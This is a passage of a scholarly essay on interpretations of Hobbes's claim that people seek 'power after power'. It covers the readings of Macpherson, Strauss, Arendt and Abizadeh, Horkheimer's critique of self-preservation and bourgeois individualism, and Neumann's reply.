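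The Canadian political theorist C. B. Macpherson, whose *The Political Theory of Possessive Individualism* (1962) is the best-known historical reading of Hobbes, denied that there was any change. The disagreement depends largely on the word "eminence", since in *Leviathan* natural faculties count as power only if they are eminent. Macpherson took this to mean superior to those of other people, whereas Field takes it to mean conspicuous, so that others notice and act accordingly. Her reading better explains why Hobbes ranked the sciences as only a small power, however superior a scientist may be to his neighbours.

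So the definition probably changed. People can still be rivals for power under the new definition, because they can compete for allegiance as well as for apples, and a follower who joins one side in a war is lost to the other. But power in *Leviathan* is positional only in some circumstances, such as when people cannot trust each other or want something they cannot share. This makes the competitive version a better argument, because we can ask whether those circumstances hold in a given case.

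### Glory

The *Elements* also contains the best evidence for a different explanation. Hobbes compared life to a race in which we must suppose "no other goal, nor no other garland, but being foremost". Felicity is continually overtaking the next person ahead, and "to forsake the course is to die". He wrote that people's appetite grows as they gain riches, honours or other power. Once they reach the height of one kind of power, they pursue another, as long as they think themselves behind anyone in anything. His examples were two Roman emperors who were not trying to make their thrones more secure. Nero took up music and poetry, and Commodus fought as a gladiator.

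Hobbes defined glory in the *Elements* as the passion we feel when we imagine our power to be greater than a rival's. If experience supports the feeling, it produces an appetite he called "aspiring", or "proceeding from one degree of power to another". This is very close to "power after power", and Hobbes does not mention insecurity here. Glory also explains why the desire has no end, because someone is nearly always ahead of us in something.

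Leo Strauss argued in *The Political Philosophy of Hobbes* (1936) that glory drives the desire. He distinguished a rational striving for power, which a moderate amount can satisfy, from an irrational striving, which has no limit. The irrational kind comes from vanity, the pleasure people take in contemplating their own power. This agrees with the calculation about the household's stores, in which a household sensibly concerned with security soon had no reason to keep building. But chapter 11 of *Leviathan* gives a cause that applies to people who would be content with moderate power, whom Strauss's explanation leaves out. Strauss noticed that power became more prominent than honour in Hobbes's later work. He suggested that Hobbes was hiding the moral basis of his thought, while Field thinks that Hobbes had changed his view of how people achieve their ends.

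More recent defenders of glory mostly accept that its role changed. In *From genus to species* (1998), Slomp argues that glory was the ultimate motive of most people, if not all, in Hobbes's earlier works, and that its place among the passions changed radically in *Leviathan*. She still considers it crucial to explaining conflict throughout his work. Her later book, *Thomas Hobbes and the Political Philosophy of Glory* (2000), adds glory to the game-theoretic analysis and criticises models that rely on a purely rational actor. In the contest above, two parties who want safety would both prefer to stay at 10 units. If each wants only to be ahead, no level of power can satisfy both, and a treaty could do little except reduce what they spend on competing. Read observes that if glory were the only good people sought, even a peaceful state would leave most of them miserable.

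Abizadeh (2011), in *Hobbes on the Causes of War*, argues that the main source of war for Hobbes is disagreement, which people take as a sign of contempt. On this view people are more fearful and prickly than aggressive, and even a trivial slight can enrage them. In *Glory and the Evolution of Hobbes's Disagreement Theory of War* (2020), he adds that *Leviathan* drops both the earlier argument that war comes primarily from vainglorious people pursuing domination and the assumption that glory is always comparative. Chapter 13 partly supports him. There, a man wants his companion to value him as highly as he values himself, and two people with modest opinions of themselves could both have that. But Hobbes didn't expect to find many such people, since he believed that nearly everyone thinks himself wiser than ordinary people.

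Even if Abizadeh is right about war, it does not follow that glory explains the endless desire for power. A man who draws his sword over "a word, a smile, a different opinion" may want an apology or revenge and nothing more. Hobbes also thought that some kinds of glory produce no effort. In the *Elements* he illustrated vainglory with the fable of a fly that sits on an axle and admires the dust it thinks it is raising, and in *Leviathan* vainglorious men like to show off but avoid danger. Glory is connected to the accumulation of power because reputation is itself a power. *Recognition and glory in Thomas Hobbes* accordingly treats glory as a way of acquiring the means to security. That may well be right about many cases, but then insecurity is again part of the explanation.

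### Market society

Macpherson thought Hobbes had described the people of a particular kind of society and mistaken them for people in general. He accepted that everyone wants some power, but denied that Hobbes's account of the body and its desires could show that everyone must keep seeking power over others. Only some people have unlimited desires, so Hobbes needed a reason why the rest cannot ignore them. Since chapters 10 and 11 seem to describe people living under a government, that reason also had to apply without constant violence.

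Macpherson compared three models of society to find one in which even contented people must seek more power. In a customary society, rank and duty fix most people's work and rewards, and those who are content can usually stay where they are. In what he called a simple market society, independent producers sell their goods but not their labour, and they too can keep their usual standard of living. In a possessive market society, labour is also for sale, and ambitious people can use their wealth to command the labour of others. A weaver in such a society might be happy with one loom for life. But if a neighbour buys ten looms, hires workers and sells cloth more cheaply, the weaver must expand too or end up working for wages. He has to acquire more to keep what he has, even though nobody has attacked him.

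This is an ingenious way to explain how moderate people get drawn in, and Hobbes's definition of a man's worth as his price gives it some support. But it depends on the claim that one person's power always opposes another's. D. J. C. Carmichael, in *C. B. Macpherson's "Hobbes": A Critique* (1983), objected that this opposition is universal only in the *Elements*. In *Leviathan* it is limited, and people can combine their powers as friends. A rich neighbour may then be a patron to the weaver as well as a danger.

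Hobbes's remarks on wealth point the same way. He thought riches had to be joined with generosity to bring power. Field notes that generosity makes no difference to what money can buy in a market but matters a great deal for winning followers. This sounds more like a nobleman and his dependants than an employer and his workforce. Hobbes also applied his argument to kings and to people fighting a civil war, who face dangers that have little to do with wages and prices. Macpherson himself complained that Hobbes had overlooked the formation of cohesive classes, which is an awkward omission if Hobbes's real subject was market society.

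Hannah Arendt offered a more political version of the historical reading in *The Origins of Totalitarianism* (1951). She argued that Hobbes had described the bourgeois, the type of person the new society required, and that reading this as a description of human nature would be unfair to him. She thought he understood that property that must keep growing needs a growing political power to protect it. A state founded on this principle has to keep expanding, and Arendt saw in it the logic of later imperialism. Horkheimer had also tied Hobbes to the rise of the bourgeoisie.

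Arendt's reading explains endless growth better than fear of loss does, because capital that stops growing may not survive as capital. But she relied heavily on what came after Hobbes. He did not recommend limitless expansion, and in chapter 29 of *Leviathan* he listed the "insatiable appetite" for enlarging dominion among the diseases of a commonwealth. A historical reading could also be right about why Hobbes found his premises obvious without showing that they are true only of his own time, since the dangers of distrust are much older than wage labour.

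### Whom each explanation covers

An uncertain future gives any agent a reason to keep a reserve if it cares what happens later and could lose the means it has. The agent need not be selfish. Lechner notes that people can also seek power for altruistic ends, and a hospital keeps spare generators for much the same reason that a merchant buys a second ship. The single-agent version therefore supports a modest claim about nearly all agents. It justifies endless growth only for an agent that has an unlimited future to protect or would give up anything for a little more safety.

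The competitive version could also apply to agents of any kind, since the contest over shares of power works the same way for households and kingdoms. But it applies only when the agents can harm each other, lack a reliable way to enforce promises, and cannot defend themselves so easily that each can safely stay as it is. An agent with no rivals does not have this reason to seek power.

If glory drives the desire, the conclusion applies only to beings that care how they compare with others or what others think of them. That may include most people in every society, but an agent could without contradiction pursue its goals and care nothing about rank. Only Macpherson's and Arendt's explanations limit the conclusion to people in certain societies. If either is right, people elsewhere may not have this endless desire, and we cannot use the behaviour Hobbes described as evidence about agents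 in general.

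## Horkheimer's essays of the 1930s on Hobbes and the bourgeois individual

Macpherson and Arendt wrote after the Second World War, but Max Horkheimer had already treated Hobbes as a philosopher of bourgeois society in his 1930 book, and he returned to him in essays of 1935 and 1936. He thought Hobbes had mistaken a kind of person produced by one society for man in general. Horkheimer called this person the bourgeois individual, who must look after himself in competition with others. Horkheimer's argument concerns selfishness, fear and self-preservation, which are not quite the basis of Hobbes's argument about power.

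### Machiavelli, Hobbes and a science of human nature

*Beginnings of the Bourgeois Philosophy of History* has chapters on Niccolò Machiavelli, Hobbes, the writers of utopias and the Italian philosopher Giambattista Vico. Horkheimer says in the foreword that the problems these thinkers addressed all arose as bourgeois society was freeing itself from the feudal system (Horkheimer, *Les débuts de la philosophie bourgeoise de l'histoire*, trans. Denis Authier, 2010).

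Machiavelli, a Florentine official who wrote in the early sixteenth century, wanted a science of how some people gain and keep power over others. Just as the new physics relied on stones falling tomorrow as they fell yesterday, Machiavelli assumed that Florentines had the same passions as ancient Romans, because otherwise lessons from Rome would be useless in Florence. Horkheimer replied that people's characters change along with the way they make their living. He did not believe that the masters of the medieval guilds already had the modern entrepreneur's character latent in them, because nobody could have developed such a character without the activity that goes with it.

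Hobbes turned Machiavelli's assumption into a theory. Galileo had explained large events by the motions of small particles, and Hobbes applied this method to people and then to states. On Horkheimer's account, Hobbes thought that whatever helps the blood circulate causes pleasure, whatever hinders it causes displeasure, and all voluntary actions follow from pleasure or displeasure. Just as we understand a clock by taking it apart and examining each wheel, Hobbes tried to understand the state by imagining it taken apart and asking what its members would be like without it.

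This method works for clocks because a wheel keeps the same teeth when it is taken out of the clock. Horkheimer denied that people are like that. He thought Machiavelli's basic error was easier to see in Hobbes, who tried to explain every change in politics, religion, morals and law from an isolated individual with properties as fixed as those of a stone. Horkheimer argued that society has laws of its own, and that we cannot understand individuals without studying those laws.

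Horkheimer nevertheless admired Hobbes, particularly for separating freedom of action from freedom of the will. Philosophers who debate whether the will is free reach one answer for everybody, rich or poor. For Hobbes, freedom is the absence of obstacles, so a man in a large prison has more of it than a man in a small one. In Horkheimer's example, a master and a slave want the same luxury by the same natural necessity, but the master can enjoy it, while the slave who takes it is put to death. Horkheimer thought that any useful discussion of freedom had to start from this difference, and that Hobbes's definition reveals it.

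### Natural law and ideology

In Horkheimer's summary of Hobbes's political argument, pleasure and displeasure are the only motives, so life is the highest good and death the worst evil. Fear makes people willing to exchange an unlimited freedom for a limited one that they can enjoy in peace. Horkheimer called the resulting contract a compromise between unlimited aggressiveness and infinite anxiety.

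Horkheimer thought that Hobbes's natural law, with its rule of self-preservation, had been progressive. Feudal powers justified their privileges by appealing to God and tradition, whereas Hobbes derived the state from the will of the people and made their welfare its purpose. Horkheimer thought the Oxford scholars who condemned Hobbes's doctrines and burned his books had understood the danger well. He also believed that meeting the demands of the bourgeoisie in Hobbes's time would have improved most people's material situation.

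But natural law also made the new order seem sacred, as divine law had done for the old one. Horkheimer used "ideology" for ideas that make a way of life appear to be the true and just one. The story of a contract contains the insight that states arise from people's vital interests, but it hides the fact that those interests differ and may come to conflict, so that a state which once served most people can end up serving a few. For example, Hobbes wanted the sovereign to make laws against idleness, and it is hard to see what people without work would have gained by the contract. Horkheimer remarked that laws against begging and vagrancy in this period forced them into manufactories under appalling conditions. In the book's next chapter, *Die Utopie* (Hungarian translation, 2020), he described them as free from serfdom but stripped of every means of support.

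Hobbes himself had raised the problem of ideology. He asked how people came to believe in spirits and separate essences, and answered that priests had promoted such doctrines to gain obedience and money. He wrote in *Leviathan* that people would have tried to burn the geometry books if the theorem about the angles of a triangle had threatened their power. He wanted the universities, which had served the Church, to teach the doctrines that the new state required.

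Horkheimer credited Hobbes and his successors with laying the foundations for the problem of ideology, but he thought deliberate fraud was too simple an explanation. He argued that philosophers had needed the sanctity of natural law for themselves as well as for their public, and that this need influenced them without their noticing. A theory could therefore be ideological even if its author was sincere. Horkheimer thought this was true of Hobbes, who had in effect raised the same question about the priests. Röhrich (2013) begins his introduction with a passage from Horkheimer's 1930 book, in which Horkheimer finds in Hobbes an open confidence in bourgeois society, whose basic laws Hobbes took to be eternal laws of nature.

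### Why Horkheimer rejected a constant human nature

In *Remarks on Philosophical Anthropology* (1935), Horkheimer expanded on his objections to the idea of a constant human nature. Philosophical anthropology was a movement in German philosophy that looked for the basic structure of human existence. Its founder, Max Scheler, wanted to show how language, conscience, tools, the state and much else arise from that structure, but Horkheimer thought nobody could do this.

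One reason was that a portrait of "man" in any period is usually a portrait of one group. Historians can describe a typical Athenian citizen of the fifth century BC, but Athens also had slaves, and the citizen's way of life depended on others doing the labour. Periods also overlap. Even in the seventeenth century, only a few groups had begun to live and think in the new bourgeois way, while most people kept to older ways.

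Horkheimer admitted that people in all periods have shared much, including practical needs and some beliefs. But he denied that these similarities must come from a fixed nature, since recurring conditions can keep producing the same traits. He even allowed that human nature might turn out to be invariable, as long as we understand this as the result of processes that continually renew themselves. It would then stay the same only while those processes continued.

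His main example of a trait with a history is the ability to keep promises, which he introduced through Hobbes. The people Hobbes described are selfish and fearful, yet they form a society by making a contract that selfish people would seem to have no reason to keep. *Remarks on Philosophical Anthropology* calls this a contradiction that Hobbes did not notice. The criticism is a little unfair, because Hobbes relied on a common power, not goodwill, to make covenants binding. It is stronger against the original covenant, since people make that one before there is a sovereign to enforce it.

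Horkheimer thought the contradiction in Hobbes was a real one in bourgeois society, where people pursue their own advantage but also rely on each other's word. Merchants can't trade unless they believe that a promise made today will be honoured next month. The law, backed by the power of the ruling class, made keeping one's word more profitable than breaking it. Over the centuries this became a moral duty, and people kept their word even when they had nothing to fear. So a selfish motive helped to produce a trait that can work against selfishness. Horkheimer thought commerce also taught sympathy, because a salesman who takes an interest in his customers has an advantage over one who doesn't.

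He believed this was ending. As large firms and power groups replaced the many independent traders, he thought, commands were replacing contracts and the economic basis for promises was shrinking. He was writing in exile from a dictatorship and may have generalised too quickly from it, since business in most countries still runs on contracts. But the example shows what he meant by saying there is no "simple yes or no" to Hobbes's picture of human beings. He wrote that the picture was ahead of its time and an important advance in the political science of the bourgeoisie, though he thought it was no longer productive.

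Horkheimer ends the essay by conceding that people should not treat the denial of a constant human nature as absolute, because happiness and misery run through all of history and "human beings as they are have their limits". He adds that overlooking those limits has bad consequences.

### Self-preservation as the law of each thing

The argument most relevant to Hobbes comes near the start of *Egoism and the Freedom Movement* (1936). Early modern thinkers stopped deriving human nature from the Bible and began to study it as part of nature. Horkheimer thought their supposedly neutral science still contained the value judgement that perishing is the greatest evil for everything in nature, and that self-preservation, with the activity that belongs to it, is the highest good.

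Horkheimer wrote that the Renaissance theory of the emotions established this doctrine, especially in the work of two sixteenth-century Italians, the physician and mathematician Girolamo Cardano and the philosopher of nature Bernardino Telesio. He added that they drew on ancient doctrines, which he did not name here, and that Hobbes and the Dutch philosopher Baruch Spinoza then elaborated it systematically. His account takes one sentence, with a footnote to the historians Wilhelm Dilthey and Bernhard Groethuysen. It covers the origin of the principle of self-preservation but does not trace the idea that people must keep acquiring power.

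Horkheimer called this view of nature individualistic, because it makes each separate thing's own preservation its "law and standard". He said it corresponds to the social condition of the bourgeois individual. In a passage quoted on the Telos Press blog, he wrote that each person in this condition must care for himself as best he can, and that "economic advantage is the natural law under which individual life proceeds". In his account, a person meets other people's needs only because he has to produce things they will buy.

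Horkheimer then described a circular process. People who live by looking after themselves naturally suppose that everything else does so too, and they develop a theory of non-human nature on this model without intending any reference to society. They then project the theory "back onto man", which makes the claim that human beings are self-preserving individuals look like a scientific discovery. Hobbes's comparison in *De Cive* of the impulse to shun death with the fall of a stone illustrates this last step. The comparison makes the impulse seem natural, but if Horkheimer is right, Hobbes could find it in nature because people like him had already modelled nature on themselves.

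He offered the loop as an interpretation, with little evidence that any of these thinkers went through it. Galileo's physics explains part of it more simply, since bodies that keep moving unless something stops them are an obvious model for creatures that try to stay in existence. But a philosopher still has to choose which features of bodies to apply to people, and the motion of bodies provides no model for storing food or having opinions about one's neighbours.

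### How bourgeois society practises and condemns egoism

Most of the 1936 essay is about why nearly all the philosophers of a competitive society condemned egoism, which Hobbes's theory does not explain. People in a competitive economy have to develop what Horkheimer called the "egoistic, exclusionary, hostile sides of their being" to survive, so we might expect their philosophers to defend egoism.

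This was true even of writers who otherwise disagreed. Luther and Calvin thought human nature was thoroughly corrupt, and Rousseau thought it was originally good. Horkheimer noted that the first view usually went with an interest in oppressing people and the second with an interest in freeing them. But Rousseau agreed that the impulses Luther and Calvin condemned were bad, and disputed only where they came from and how common they were. His follower Robespierre divided human conduct into virtue and vice almost as strictly as a Puritan.

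Horkheimer gave two reasons for this agreement. The first is that everybody has an interest in some restraint, because competition destroys itself without it. Merchants who cheat and rob whenever they can will soon have no market. The second is that the agreement served the owners of property. For the poor, morality meant discipline and resignation. Their competition with one another for work was welcome, but when they combined to demand more, moralists called them selfish, a charge they did not make against employers who refused to pay higher wages.

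In Horkheimer's account, condemning egoism helps an egoistic society to work, while defending egoism openly embarrasses it. His example was Bernard Mandeville, who argued in *The Fable of the Bees* that private vices produce public benefits. The people whose conduct Mandeville had described most accurately least wanted to read about it, and the philosopher George Berkeley wrote a refutation. Horkheimer also recalled Renaissance paintings in which rich donors with sly, merciless faces kneel as humble saints beneath the cross.

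Much of the essay traces the same pattern through popular leaders, from Cola di Rienzo in fourteenth-century Rome to Robespierre. These leaders needed the support of the poor but mainly served property owners, so they could not give the poor much of what they wanted. Instead, they asked the poor to reform themselves. The friar Savonarola, who dominated Florence in the 1490s, told people who wanted revenge on the fallen Medici to consider their own sins. Robespierre's government capped wages as well as prices, and the workers of Paris did not come to his aid when his enemies moved against him in July 1794. Some shouted against the wage limits as he went to his execution.

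Hobbes fits this pattern only in part. Horkheimer mentioned Hobbes's doctrine of dangerous human aggressiveness as the view that Rousseau opposed, and Hobbes did want a strong government to restrain people. But Hobbes wrote in chapter 13 of *Leviathan* that the desires and passions are in themselves no sin. He objected to what people do when nobody can stop them, but he was closer to Mandeville than to Calvin in that he did not want to make them ashamed of their desires.

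### The missing passage on power

In these three works, Horkheimer bases his account of Hobbes's view of human nature on self-preservation, fear and egoism. He neither quotes nor analyses the sentence about "power after power". He comes closest in the 1930 book, where he writes that the state of nature is characterised by the unlimited appetite of the isolated individual and by that individual's fear of everything else.

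The phrase leaves out what is distinctive in chapter 11 of *Leviathan*, although it sounds similar. Hobbes's argument there applies even to people who would be content with moderate power, whereas Horkheimer's isolated individual has an unlimited appetite from the start. In Horkheimer's summary, insecurity makes people give up some of their freedom and submit to a sovereign, while in chapter 11 it makes them acquire more power. Hobbes makes both claims about insecurity, but in different arguments.

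Horkheimer also claims that life was the highest good for Hobbes. This is compatible with Hobbes's denial that there is a highest good, since Hobbes meant a good that would bring desire to rest, and being alive does not do that. But if we start from Horkheimer's claim, power becomes only a means of staying alive, and we overlook people who want it to secure a pleasant life or whatever else they may come to desire.

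His choice of texts may partly explain the omission. The comparison of the state to a clock comes from the preface to *De Cive*, a book with no chapters on felicity or power. But he also quoted *Leviathan*, so he had access to the passage. He seems to have been more interested in how Hobbes built a state out of isolated individuals than in why those individuals never stop acquiring.

Horkheimer did describe endless acquisition when he wrote about the bourgeoisie itself. In the 1936 essay, a friend advises the Augsburg banker Jacob Fugger to retire, and Fugger replies that he wants to make a profit for as long as he can. This is very close to Hobbes's desire that "ceaseth only in death". Horkheimer thought the new economy required people who were attached to the activity of making money, whatever it involved, and that each generation had to train the next in this attitude. He did not explain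 Fugger's desire by insecurity, an explanation that would hardly fit one of the richest men in Europe. Unlike Macpherson's weaver, who has to expand his business to keep his independence, Fugger could stop but has become someone who doesn't want to.

### Whether a theory that fits one society is true only there

Even if Horkheimer is right that a doctrine of self-preservation suits a competitive society, people in other societies may preserve themselves too. Competition might have created the trait, or it might have led philosophers to notice a trait that people have everywhere. Horkheimer's own account of physics illustrates the difference. He held that the origins of modern science were inseparable from the growth of technology and industry, but he did not suggest that physical laws were different under feudalism.

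Horkheimer would probably answer that people differ from stones because society helps to make them what they are. He argued that competition gives people a reason to become harder and more suspicious, and that families, schools and churches pass on the character an economy needs. His 1930 book also offers a way to explain traits that appear in every society. People in all periods have wanted justice, he argued there, because every society so far has divided those who rule from those who work. He expected the content of that desire to change if the division ended. Self-preservation might likewise be the dominant concern of human beings because its social cause has been constant.

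This is a good reply to the argument that a universal trait must be innate, but it makes Horkheimer's position hard to test. If a trait varies between societies, he can say history formed it, and if it doesn't vary, he can say history has so far been uniform. The best evidence would come from a society without the conditions he blamed, but he thought no such society had yet existed.

His genealogy creates a further problem. If Cardano and Telesio took the principle of self-preservation from ancient authors, then people had already found it plausible in societies that depended on slaves and had no modern bourgeoisie. Horkheimer could reply that an old idea had acquired a new function. *Remarks on Philosophical Anthropology* makes this point about "freedom", which meant one thing to rebellious Roman slaves and another to nineteenth-century economists who wanted to abolish support for the poor.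 A new function may explain why self-preservation became so central in the seventeenth century, but Horkheimer would then be conceding that the principle itself did not need bourgeois society.

The most serious objection is that Hobbes's argument about power depends more on people's situation than on their character. It requires that they care about satisfying their later desires and could lose the means to do so. A medieval peasant with a family and an uncertain harvest met both conditions, although he had never bought or sold labour and may have been devoted to his neighbours. Horkheimer himself did not expect the underlying motives to disappear. Describing the better society he hoped for, he wrote that people provide for their needs and defend themselves because they "cannot escape from the longing for happiness and the fear of death". So even a complete history of the bourgeois character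 would not confine Hobbes's premises to the bourgeois era.

Such a history could still show that society affects how much power a moderate person needs. Horkheimer observed that in the Middle Ages poverty was a misfortune but not a fault, and a Christian neighbour had a right to be helped. In the modern age everyone became responsible for himself, and a swing on the stock exchange could turn a benefactor of humanity into a nobody overnight. A household needs to store less food if it can count on its neighbours after a fire. Hobbes would have agreed that society makes this kind of difference, since his sovereign also reduces the need for reserves. Horkheimer thought the sovereign's protection did not go far enough, because people under a strong government can still lose their livelihood through competition. He wanted them to organise their work together to meet everyone's needs, as part of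 a struggle for "real security against suffering and death". He accepted, though, that no system could remove all the sorrow of being mortal.

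## Reason as a tool of self-preservation in Horkheimer's work of the 1940s

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that in both the 1930s and the 1940s, Horkheimer argued that people who pursue only their own interests can end up undermining them. At first he blamed this on an irrational society, but by the 1940s he blamed rationality itself. The bourgeois individual asks only what will help him survive, and Horkheimer now believed this was what people had come to mean by reason.

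Horkheimer, in *The End of Reason*, gave a short version of the argument in 1941. He and Adorno extended it in *Dialectic of Enlightenment*, and he restated it in *Eclipse of Reason*, which grew out of lectures he gave at Columbia in 1944. None of these works sets the argument out in order, but together they support this reconstruction:

1. People once thought that reason could tell them what was worth wanting, and they have stopped believing this.
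2. They now call thinking rational when it fits means to ends efficiently.
3. Self-preservation is the end that remains.
4. To preserve themselves, people give up more and more of what makes them particular persons.
5. Eventually they have no self left for whose sake they could go on preserving their lives.

These steps describe a history, so Horkheimer had to explain what caused each of them as well as why one might follow from another.

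### How reason lost its authority over ends

Horkheimer wrote that people had derived the ideas of freedom, justice and truth from an ideal of reason. But rationalist philosophers also demanded that knowledge be clear and distinct, and sceptics and empiricists found that the rationalists' own ideas, such as innate ideas and final causes, failed this standard. Horkheimer thought that by 1941 anyone who appealed to human dignity only aroused the suspicion that they were hiding their real reasons or had none. The choice between democracy and fascism had come to seem a matter of preference rather than reason.

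Horkheimer thought the sceptics were partly right. Reason can represent everyone only if their interests agree, and in a divided society they don't. Moralists asked the poor to restrain their desires for a common good in which they had little share. Voltaire called reason God's incomprehensible gift to mankind, but he also wrote that he and his allies had never intended to enlighten shoemakers and servants.

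Horkheimer used John Locke's list of what reason does to show what was left of it. Locke wrote that people use reason to discover truths, put them in order, see how they are connected and draw conclusions. He also noted that the word "reason" can mean a purpose, or final cause. Horkheimer thought that the functions on the list still counted as rational but that purpose no longer did. He summed up what remained as "the optimum adaptation of means to ends", which is as useful in war as in business. When dictators appeal to reason, he wrote, they mean that they have the most tanks and that others should be rational enough to give in.

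### Why self-preservation is the end that remains

Efficient reasoning about means does not favour any particular end. A man can use it to build a cathedral or to smuggle cigarettes. The third step therefore needs more support than the first two provide.

Part of the argument is that self-preservation is the default goal. Horkheimer and Adorno write in *Dialectic of Enlightenment* that if all feelings have equal value, self-preservation "seems to offer the most plausible maxim for action" (quoted in Jean, *From absolutism to fascism*, 2019). Whatever else people want, they usually have to stay alive to get it. The thesis of instrumental convergence relies on a similar observation, but in that thesis survival remains a means to other goals.

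Horkheimer also had a social explanation. People can satisfy their wants only through society, so they must know where their advantage lies and adapt to those with more power. He thought only small groups with plenty to live on had ever been free to choose among values, and even they did whatever would preserve their privileges when a decision affected the basis of those privileges.

This reasonably explains why self-preservation might dominate a competitive society, but it doesn't show that reason requires anyone to put survival first. Horkheimer himself gave examples of people who didn't, such as lovers who broke the Nazi racial laws and ended up in concentration camps. Others thought the lovers had been neither reasonable nor clever. He called love the "irreconcilable foe of the prevailing rationality", because lovers preserve neither themselves nor the group.

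A more serious difficulty is that Horkheimer used the term "self-preservation" very broadly, arguing that it may even require a person to die. A landowner who died defending the state could think that something of himself would survive in the property he left to his children, since the state's laws guaranteed the inheritance. But if dying for one's estate counts as self-preservation, it is hard to think of anything a landowner might do for his own benefit that would not. Using the term this broadly makes the claim that self-preservation is the only end left harder to refute but less informative.

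### How people give up the self to preserve it

Horkheimer and Adorno's best-known example of this sacrifice comes from Homer. In *The Concept of Enlightenment*, the first chapter of their book, they retell how Odysseus sails past the Sirens, whose song is so alluring that nobody who hears it escapes. He plugs his crew's ears with wax, orders them to row, and has himself tied to the mast so that he can hear the song but not act on it. The stronger the temptation grows, the more tightly he has himself bound. Horkheimer and Adorno compare him to later members of the bourgeoisie, who refused happiness more firmly as their growing power brought it within reach. They use the story as an allegory, so it illustrates what people give up for self-control but is not evidence that history took this course. They also connect control of one's own desires with mastery over nature.

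According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's account of *Eclipse of Reason*, Horkheimer thought people come to value even health, wealth and happiness only for their usefulness. A clerk might take a walk on Sunday to work better on Monday, and work on Monday to afford to go on living. Each activity has a purpose, but if he does nothing for its own sake, he cannot say what they are all for.

*The End of Reason* gives a historical cause, the loss of secure property. Horkheimer believed that such property had helped to make people into individuals. A shopkeeper who meant to leave his shop to his son had to remember his promises, plan years ahead and keep a steady character. Large monopolies and then dictatorship took away this security. People were left with only short-term opportunities, which required quick reactions more than reflection. As an extreme case, Horkheimer described prisoners released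 from the camps who had adopted their jailers' jargon and insisted that they had not been treated so badly. He thought that, in a way, they had to do this to survive.

Horkheimer wrote that "self-preservation has lost its 'self'". He meant that a body may go on living but no longer belong to someone who connects its past with its future and can benefit from having survived. He surely exaggerated when he wrote that neither conscience nor egoism was left. A few lines later he allowed that morality had survived in people who knew that the reality they were yielding to was not the right one.

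In chapter 11 of *Leviathan*, people seek more power to secure what they will desire in the future. The individual Horkheimer describes at this point, by contrast, "no longer has any future to care for" and has only to follow orders. Such a person has little reason to build up a second store of food. Hobbes's argument assumes that people care about their future, so it would fail if they cared only about getting through the day, which is the condition that Horkheimer's argument ends with.

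In *The End of Reason*, it is mostly organisations that accumulate power. Horkheimer compared monopolies to criminal rackets, which protect their clients and exploit them. As the police became more centralised and communications improved, small bribes were no longer enough, and a racket had to pay for machinery and political connections. It could recover these costs only if it did not have to share the spoils, which drove rackets to merge. He thought large firms followed the same course until they were struggling for world conquest. This resembles the competitive version of Hobbes's argument, because an organisation has to grow to keep its place. But Horkheimer derived this need to grow from the cost of large investments, and he did not mention Hobbes.

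Horkheimer explained endless striving by individuals differently. He argued that Protestantism and the new economic system had taught people who once worked for salvation to seek "profit for profit's sake, power for power's sake". Hobbes's man of moderate desires, by contrast, always seeks power as a means to something else.

### Hobbes's place and Spinoza's maxim

The English text of *The End of Reason* does not name Hobbes. Jean found that Horkheimer added him to the German version, *Vernunft und Selbsterhaltung* ("Reason and Self-Preservation"). The English text describes Joseph de Maistre, a French opponent of the Revolution, as a belated absolutist who told people to give up reason for reason's sake. In the German version, both Hobbes and de Maistre preach that people should renounce their own judgement for all time. This is roughly fair to Hobbes, whose subjects agree to treat the sovereign's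 judgements as their own, but "for all time" leaves out their right to resist anyone who comes to kill them.

Hobbes appears in at least two passages of *Dialectic of Enlightenment*. In one, Horkheimer and Adorno write that the Enlightenment spirit has served rulers who conspire against their peoples since the time of Machiavelli and Hobbes. In the other, they group Hobbes with Machiavelli and Mandeville as "somber writers of the early bourgeois period", who spoke up for egoism and recognised society as a destructive force. They prefer these writers to the later classical economists, who claimed that private interests harmonise. Jean objects that this seems to reverse Hobbes's view, since he thought people destroyed one another without a state and founded one to stop it. She suggests that Horkheimer and Adorno were reading him through Sigmund Freud, who held that every civilisation requires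 people to renounce some of their instincts. Hobbes's subjects give up most of their natural right in return for safety, which on a Freudian reading means giving up part of themselves.

Neither passage deals with the desire for power after power. Jürgen Habermas, a critical theorist of the next generation, wrote in *The Entwinement of Myth and Enlightenment* (1982) that the "dark writers" Machiavelli, Hobbes and Mandeville had always appealed to Horkheimer. But he thought that in *Dialectic of Enlightenment* Horkheimer and Adorno turned to darker ones, the Marquis de Sade and Friedrich Nietzsche.

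In *The Concept of Enlightenment*, Horkheimer and Adorno take their formula for self-preservation from Baruch Spinoza, who wrote that "the endeavor of preserving oneself is the first and only basis of virtue". They call this the true maxim of all Western civilisation and say it settles the religious and philosophical differences of the bourgeoisie. They do not mention Hobbes anywhere in the essay.

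If Spinoza supplies the formula, the prominence of self-preservation in the book is not evidence that its main idea came from Hobbes. Hobbes could still have been an indirect influence, since Spinoza knew his work. But Horkheimer had written in 1936 that both men developed an older doctrine, so he did not treat Hobbes as the source. Spinoza's maxim also leaves out Hobbes's argument about power. In chapter 11 of *Leviathan*, people seek power because they cannot otherwise secure a good life. The maxim makes self-preservation the basis of virtue, without mentioning insecurity or the need to acquire more.

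Quoting Spinoza also raises a problem for Horkheimer and Adorno. Spinoza thought that people guided by reason would above all seek understanding, and would want for others the good they want for themselves. For him, preserving oneself did not mean adapting to whoever has power. Horkheimer and Adorno could answer that they wanted a maxim on which very different thinkers agreed. But then the quotation shows only that these thinkers used the same words, and they may not have meant the same thing by "oneself".

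### Whether absolutism and fascism have the same root

Jean argues that Horkheimer and Adorno linked Hobbes to fascism through their view of human beings more than through his account of the state. On her reading, they thought self-preservation makes people without power adapt to any regime that lets them live, while it makes those with power want to keep and increase it, and so look for better ways to dominate everyone else. In the preface to the 1941 volume of the Institute's journal, Horkheimer wrote that fascist leaders, who changed their ideologies to suit the situation, were putting into practice what political theorists since Machiavelli and Hobbes had professed.

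Franz Neumann, a legal scholar and Horkheimer's colleague at the Institute, disagreed. He named his study of National Socialism *Behemoth* (1942) after Hobbes's book about England under the Long Parliament, which he read as a picture of complete lawlessness. "The national socialist state is no Leviathan", he wrote. Hobbes's sovereign holds power by the people's consent, for reasons they can understand, and Neumann thought this theory was incompatible with a system that completely sacrifices the individual. He conceded that the Leviathan swallows society, but "not all of it". In a 1937 essay, he had also argued that law in Hobbes is more than the sovereign's will because it is based on a natural law meant to preserve human life.

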